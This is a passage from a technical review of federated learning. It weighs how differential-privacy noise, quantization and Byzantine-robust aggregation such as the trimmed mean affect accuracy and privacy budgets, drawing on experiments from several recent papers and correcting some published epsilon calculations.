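The table gives the results after 60 rounds. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that belong to the minority class with the share of minority-class cases that the model flags.

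| Condition | Accuracy | Minority-class F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 84.1% | 0.722 | 0.400 |
| FedAvg, attacked | 67.7% | 0.030 | 1.578 |
| Noise only, attacked | 66.3% | 0.024 | 1.571 |
| Trimmed mean only, attacked | 76.7% | 0.393 | 0.495 |
| Noise and trimmed mean, attacked | 65.1% | 0.119 | 1.028 |

Nayak emphasizes that the combined system has about four times the F1 of FedAvg under attack. The system is also 2.6 points less accurate than FedAvg under attack, and its F1 is a sixth of what FedAvg reaches without an attack.

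Under attack, none of the systems is much use for detecting fraud. A model that never flags anything would be correct about 70 per cent of the time, more often than attacked FedAvg, the noise-only system or the combined one. A model that flags everything would have an F1 of about 0.46, higher than even the trimmed mean without noise.

Attacked FedAvg had a loss of 1.578, whereas a model that gave every case a 30 per cent probability of belonging to the minority class would have a loss of about 0.61. Attacked FedAvg must therefore have been confidently wrong in many cases. If all honest updates were equal, the attack would only have slowed training to a quarter of its normal speed, because with 25 per cent of clients attacking at s = 2, the average would retain 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 of the honest step.

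Uneven data could explain this. Attackers who hold more than a third of the minority-class examples can reverse what the model learns about that class under averaging. If each class is split independently and as unevenly as Nayak chose, five of 20 clients hold more than a third of a given class about a quarter of the time.

Nayak also varied the proportion of attackers from 0 to 35 per cent. Below about 20 per cent, both plain averaging and the trimmed mean stayed close to the accuracy of clean FedAvg. At 35 per cent, plain averaging fell to 32 per cent accuracy, as expected, because the average step is then −0.05 times the honest one. The main experiment used 25 per cent attackers, just above the level where plain averaging starts to fail. At 15 per cent, a comparison with attacked FedAvg would have shown almost no benefit from robust aggregation.

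The same test suggests that, without attackers, the trimmed mean loses little accuracy. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) reports that a different robust rule matched FedAvg on every dataset when there were no attackers.

Noise lowered accuracy by 1.4 points under plain averaging and by 11.6 points under the trimmed mean. This difference agrees with the theory that noise weakens robust rules, but it is only weak evidence for it, because attacked FedAvg was already worse than a model that never flags anything and had little accuracy left to lose. A fairer test would add noise without attackers, but Nayak doesn't report one. The noise-only system also clips updates, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of noise, and there are no repeated runs to show how much of any difference is due to chance.

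### How much privacy the noise provides

The accuracy figures mean little without the privacy level. Nayak gives the formula

ε ≈ (q/σ) · √(2T ln(1/δ)),

where σ is the noise multiplier of 0.20, T is the number of rounds and q is the probability that a client takes part in a round. With q = 1/20 and δ = 0.00001, the total is about 9.3. But all 20 clients take part in every round, so q should be 1.

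The formula also omits a term. Let r be the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Standard accounting with Rényi differential privacy, a variant of differential privacy that makes losses over many rounds easier to add up, gives a total of

ε = Tr²/2 + r · √(2T ln(1/δ)).

For a server that receives every message, the guarantee compares a client's clipped update with no update, so the sensitivity is C and r = 1/0.20 = 5. This gives ε = 750 + 186 = 936. If the guarantee must also hide which of two datasets a client has, the sensitivity doubles and ε is about 3,400. Even for an observer who sees only the plain average of 20 noisy updates, ε would be about 79.

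Nayak tested noise multipliers up to 1.8, for which the published formula gives ε ≈ 1 and the corrected calculation gives about 30. By that level, the combined system had lost most of its advantage over the noise-only system. In this experiment, robust aggregation therefore largely stopped helping at noise levels well below those needed for a useful privacy guarantee against the server.

### The cost with a trusted server

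A trusted server can add much less noise. In ByzULDP, the algorithm from *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026), such a server aggregates the clients' momentum messages with a robust rule and then adds the noise. The privacy guarantee covers a client's entire dataset over all rounds.

They trained image classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 1,000 clients, 250 of them Byzantine, and two classes of images per client. The attacks were A Little Is Enough, inner-product manipulation, bit-flipping and mimicry of an honest client. Their baseline was plain averaging without attackers at each privacy level, so it corresponds to noisy FedAvg. Several robust rules did well without privacy noise. With noise, the trimmed mean was consistently the most accurate rule under attack, but it was still less accurate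 than the baseline. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians were no longer accurate enough to be useful.

The aggregation rules differ in how much noise they need. When one client changes its message, the plain average of 1,000 messages moves by a thousandth of that change. The trimmed mean averages the middle 500 values, so it moves by at most a five-hundredth. Xiang and colleagues use a slightly looser bound, which makes the noise about 2.2 times as large as for the plain average. The median needs far more noise because its sensitivity is high, which is why Gu and colleagues avoided it in DP-BREM.

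They also prove a lower bound on the remaining squared gradient that separates the costs. With M clients, f of them Byzantine, and G² as the measure of how much honest clients differ, it is at least of the order of

(f/M)·G² + (1 + f/M) · dG² ln(1/δ)/(ε²(M − f)²).

The first part of the bound is the accuracy loss from Byzantine clients, and the second is the loss from privacy. Tolerating 250 attackers among 1,000 clients increases the privacy part by a quarter, through the factor 1 + f/M. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the privacy part is larger for models with more than about 2,400 parameters, if one ignores the constants the theorem omits. The bound comes from specially constructed problems with a single minimum, so it can't predict the accuracy of a neural network.

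### Why coarser messages can leak less

Rounding costs some accuracy but can also improve privacy. In *The Effect of Quantization in Federated Learning*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that rounding cannot weaken privacy when clients round after adding the noise, because processing a private message cannot make it less private. They also show that fewer quantization levels give a stronger guarantee for the same noise. Earlier work had concluded that quantization harms privacy because it treated rounding error as increasing an update's sensitivity.

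Suppose two clients have clipped values of 0.5 and −0.5 for one parameter, and each adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Without quantization, an extreme noisy value can be any number of times more likely to come from one client than from the other, so no finite ε holds with δ = 0. With quantization, each client clamps its noisy value to between −1 and 1, then stochastically rounds it to −1 or 1. The client with 0.5 sends 1 with probability 0.67, and the client with −0.5 sends 1 with probability 0.33. Each message is then about twice as likely to come from one client as from the other, so ε ≈ 0.69.

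ε rises to about 1.2 with four evenly spaced levels and to about 1.5 with 64, because more levels let the server distinguish strong evidence from weak, which a single bit mixes together. Clamping also limits what the server learns, because it merges the extreme values that would reveal the most.

Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 150 rounds on CIFAR-10 images divided evenly among 100 clients, then ran a membership inference attack based on the model's loss on each image. With the same amount of noise, models trained with fewer quantization levels leaked less membership information but also classified images less accurately.

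Quantization doesn't necessarily improve the tradeoff between privacy and accuracy. If the noise is much larger than the update, reducing the noisy number to a single bit preserves about 64 per cent of its statistical information. A client that instead raised the variance of its noise by 57 per cent and sent the number at full precision would lose as much information and gain about as much privacy, so the benefit of using one bit here is the bandwidth it saves.

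Kang and colleagues also overstate the protection against the server. They say that noise with a variance of 0.03 gives client-level privacy with ε = 5, but the Rényi formula above gives an ε of about 2,800 if the server sees a client's unquantized message in all 150 rounds.

### Privacy from rounding alone

The Randomized Quantization Mechanism, which Youn, Ziani and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Randomized Quantization is All You Need for Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, adds no separate noise. For a gradient coordinate between −c and c, a client does the following:

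1. It extends the range by a margin Δ on each side and places m evenly spaced levels across it.
2. It keeps the two outermost levels and each of the others with probability q.
3. It rounds the coordinate stochastically to one of the two nearest levels that remain.

For example, with c = 1, Δ = 1 and the levels −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the value 0.5 would normally become 0 or 1. If the client drops both of those levels, it chooses between −1 and 2 with equal probability. The expected value is still 0.5, but the message carries much less information about the original value. The margin is necessary for the same reason as in PRoBit+.

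For one coordinate in one round, the mechanism guarantees an ε of at most

ln(2(1 − q)²(1 + c/Δ)) + m · ln(1/(1 − q)).

This grows with the number of levels m. In one of the main settings (m = 16, Δ = c, q = 0.42), it gives 9.0, while the exact output probabilities give about 5.5. Both figures are large for a single parameter, and a client sends one message per parameter. Youn and colleagues rely on secure aggregation to hide individual messages and leave the theory for whole updates and many clients to future work.

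The experiment trained a classifier for handwritten characters with 3,400 clients, 40 per round, and quantized each parameter to 16 levels, or four bits. The mechanism was more accurate than the Poisson Binomial Mechanism, then the leading alternative, and had a lower Rényi privacy loss. It was less accurate than clipped gradient descent without noise. That baseline already includes the accuracy lost to clipping, so the gap to ordinary FedAvg could be larger.

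*Privacy-Preserving Quantized Federated Learning with Diverse Precision* (2025) compared another private quantizer with the simpler method of adding Laplace noise and then rounding. With six bits and ε = 0.1, the private quantizer's expected distortion was about 300 times smaller. The way a client randomizes its message can therefore greatly affect distortion, even at the same ε and number of bits.

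### Claims of accuracy close to FedAvg

*Adaptive Quantization and Differential Privacy Federated Learning Framework* (IEEE Transactions on Mobile Computing, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim. Its method reportedly trains convolutional networks on datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR to an accuracy that "approaches" that of FedAvg without privacy, using fewer than four bits per number and privacy budgets as low as 1.0. It adds noise and changes the number of quantization levels during training, depending on how much the gradients vary and how far the model has converged.

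The claim compares the method with clean FedAvg, the most demanding of the three baselines, in training without Byzantine clients. The abstract doesn't specify whether the privacy budget covers one round or all of them, or whether it applies to one record or a whole client. It also doesn't specify how close "approaches" is, or whether the method comes close at a budget of 1.0 or only at weaker privacy settings.

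Quantization at high precision barely reduces accuracy. *DisAgg* (2026) compared ordinary federated training with training on integers in the format its secure aggregation protocol uses, which allows 53 bits per value. The final accuracy was nearly the same except on CIFAR-100, where it differed by about 4 per cent. The main cause was the step before rounding, which clips every model parameter to the range from −2 to 2. An experiment that compares training with and without quantization may therefore mostly measure the effect of clipping.

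### The missing comparison

To properly separate each protection's effect on accuracy, an experiment would have to switch privacy noise, quantization and robust aggregation on and off independently and test every combination against the same attacks. Testing the eight combinations under six attacks and without attackers would make 56 conditions before any repeats, which should be feasible for the small image networks common in this field. No published study appears to have done this, and the closest ones leave out different parts of the design.

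| Experiment | Privacy noise | Compression | Aggregation under attack | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nayak | None and several levels | None | Average, trimmed mean | No compression |
| Xiang and colleagues | None and several levels | None | Several robust rules | No compression, no attacked average |
| Xia and colleagues | Two levels per dataset | Random projection at three rates | Krum, median, trimmed mean | No run without noise or compression |
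| Lan and colleagues | With and without | One bit or full precision | Average, vote, geometric median | No private method at full precision |

*Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) also varies the noise and the number of Byzantine clients together, but does not add quantization.

A study comparing these accuracy costs would need to control several things that now differ between papers. All systems should use the same clipping bound, including those without noise, and those with noise should have the same total ε for the same unit of protection. Each system needs its own well-tuned step size, because the effect of a poor one can be mistaken for a lack of robustness. Attackers should be allowed to send updates without adding the noise or using the compressor that honest clients use.

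The accuracy lost to noise can depend on the attack, so losses measured in separate experiments cannot simply be added. On CIFAR-10, Xia and colleagues doubled the noise from a very low level. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points without attackers and by 2.6 to 5.0 points with a trimmed mean under the six attacks, so the losses from noise and attack were roughly additive, though ε was above 300 at both noise levels. On Fashion-MNIST, the loss from stronger noise varied far more with the attack, from 1 point under Min-Sum to 23 under label flipping.
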